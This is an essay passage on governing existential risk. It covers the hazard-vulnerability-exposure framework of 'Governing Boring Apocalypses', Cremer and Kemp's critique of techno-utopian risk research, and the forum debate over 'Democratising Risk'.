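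Researchers who study earthquakes, floods and famines often spend less effort on the probability of the event than on why it would do so much harm. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply their approach to existential risk, which they write as

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as badly built houses. Exposure is how the two come into contact, here because the houses stand in an earthquake zone. The formula is more a way to organise the problem than a calculation, since nobody has units for vulnerability.

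The "boring apocalypses" in the title are slow collapses without a spectacular cause. Liu and colleagues draw on historical research suggesting that civilisations often declined gradually, and that even a small shock could bring down an already weak one. They treat growing demand for resources as a form of exposure. Overfishing and deforestation may not harm most people for years, even while wearing down the natural systems everyone depends on.

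Vulnerabilities have different origins. Some are part of being human, such as needing food and air. Others result from a failure to act, such as having no alternative food supply for a volcanic winter, or from careless choices, such as relying on a few staple crops or putting the same flawed chip in computers all over the world. A few are deliberate. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning because it thinks this deters an attack, even though warning systems make mistakes. Laws can address most of these vulnerabilities, but not basic needs such as food.

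A government that follows this approach can avoid some of the difficult comparisons. It can strengthen a power grid without knowing whether a fuel shortage, a solar storm or an AI-enabled cyberattack will strain it. If stronger grids and larger food stores halved the harm from a depletion crisis and from an AI catastrophe, they would halve both expected losses, whatever the probabilities. They would also help against dangers that nobody has thought of. *What could go wrong?*, a post in the newsletter Existential Crunch, describes a 2023 report in which the United Nations disaster office looked for hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe when combined with particular vulnerabilities.

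Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so extreme that vulnerability hardly matters, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. Whether AI is one of them depends on the kind of AI catastrophe one expects. Food stores would be useful after a cyberattack, but perhaps not against a system that could outwit every attempt to resist it. Liu and colleagues accept that preventing the second kind of catastrophe is crucial, but add that less capable AI could also do great damage, for example by revealing where nuclear forces are hidden and so making a first strike more tempting.

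The approach still requires probabilities. A government with limited money has to choose between stronger grids and more varied crops, and the choice depends on whether grids or crops are more likely to fail. But engineers can inspect a grid and consult records of past blackouts, so they have much more evidence than anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe directly.

#### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

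Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that researchers on existential risk have largely ignored this work. They blame what they call the techno-utopian approach, which values humanity mainly for the vast, technologically advanced future it might create. Under Bostrom's definition, for instance, a billion peaceful years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp object to the way researchers compare risks. They think the search for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours dangers about which little is known. A complete story about extinction by AI is easier to tell because few facts constrain it, whereas the data on climate change complicate any simple story. They would ask how much something adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, rather than whether it "is an existential risk". Their example is spraying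 particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This might do no catastrophic harm by itself, but if a war stopped it for long enough, the planet would warm very quickly.

This is a fair criticism of lists that treat each hazard separately. It is a weaker reason to prefer measured risks, because the steps from warming to extinction are as speculative as those from an oil shortage to collapse.

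Cremer and Kemp also say that researchers who study existential risk tend to assume nobody can stop a powerful technology, so they recommend making AI safe and seldom consider not building it. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. They want the public to have much more say in which risks are worth taking.

The 2021 version of *Democratising Risk* caused a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One commenter thought the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted that a case existed, with a citation or two, instead of making it. The commenter also said it left out obvious replies, including the case for differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones), and didn't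 discuss how hard it is to represent future generations in a democratic process.

Cremer answered that the paper was closer to a research agenda than to a finished case. She and Kemp had pointed out that differential development lacked peer-reviewed support, and they could not have answered every counterargument without making the paper even longer and broader. The commenter replied that they should at least have answered the most obvious ones.

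The commenter seems right that a criticism of differential development should include the best argument for it. Cremer and Kemp also have a point, since the policy requires people to know years in advance which inventions will be dangerous. A ban is also difficult, because one country that refused to join could keep building the technology.

Their case for democracy does not depend on who is right about that. If experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, expertise alone cannot settle how much risk a society should accept, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to decide. Citizens choosing between the minerals programme and the AI programme would still have only the experts' ranges, but they could say whether they feared a disaster more than wasting their money.
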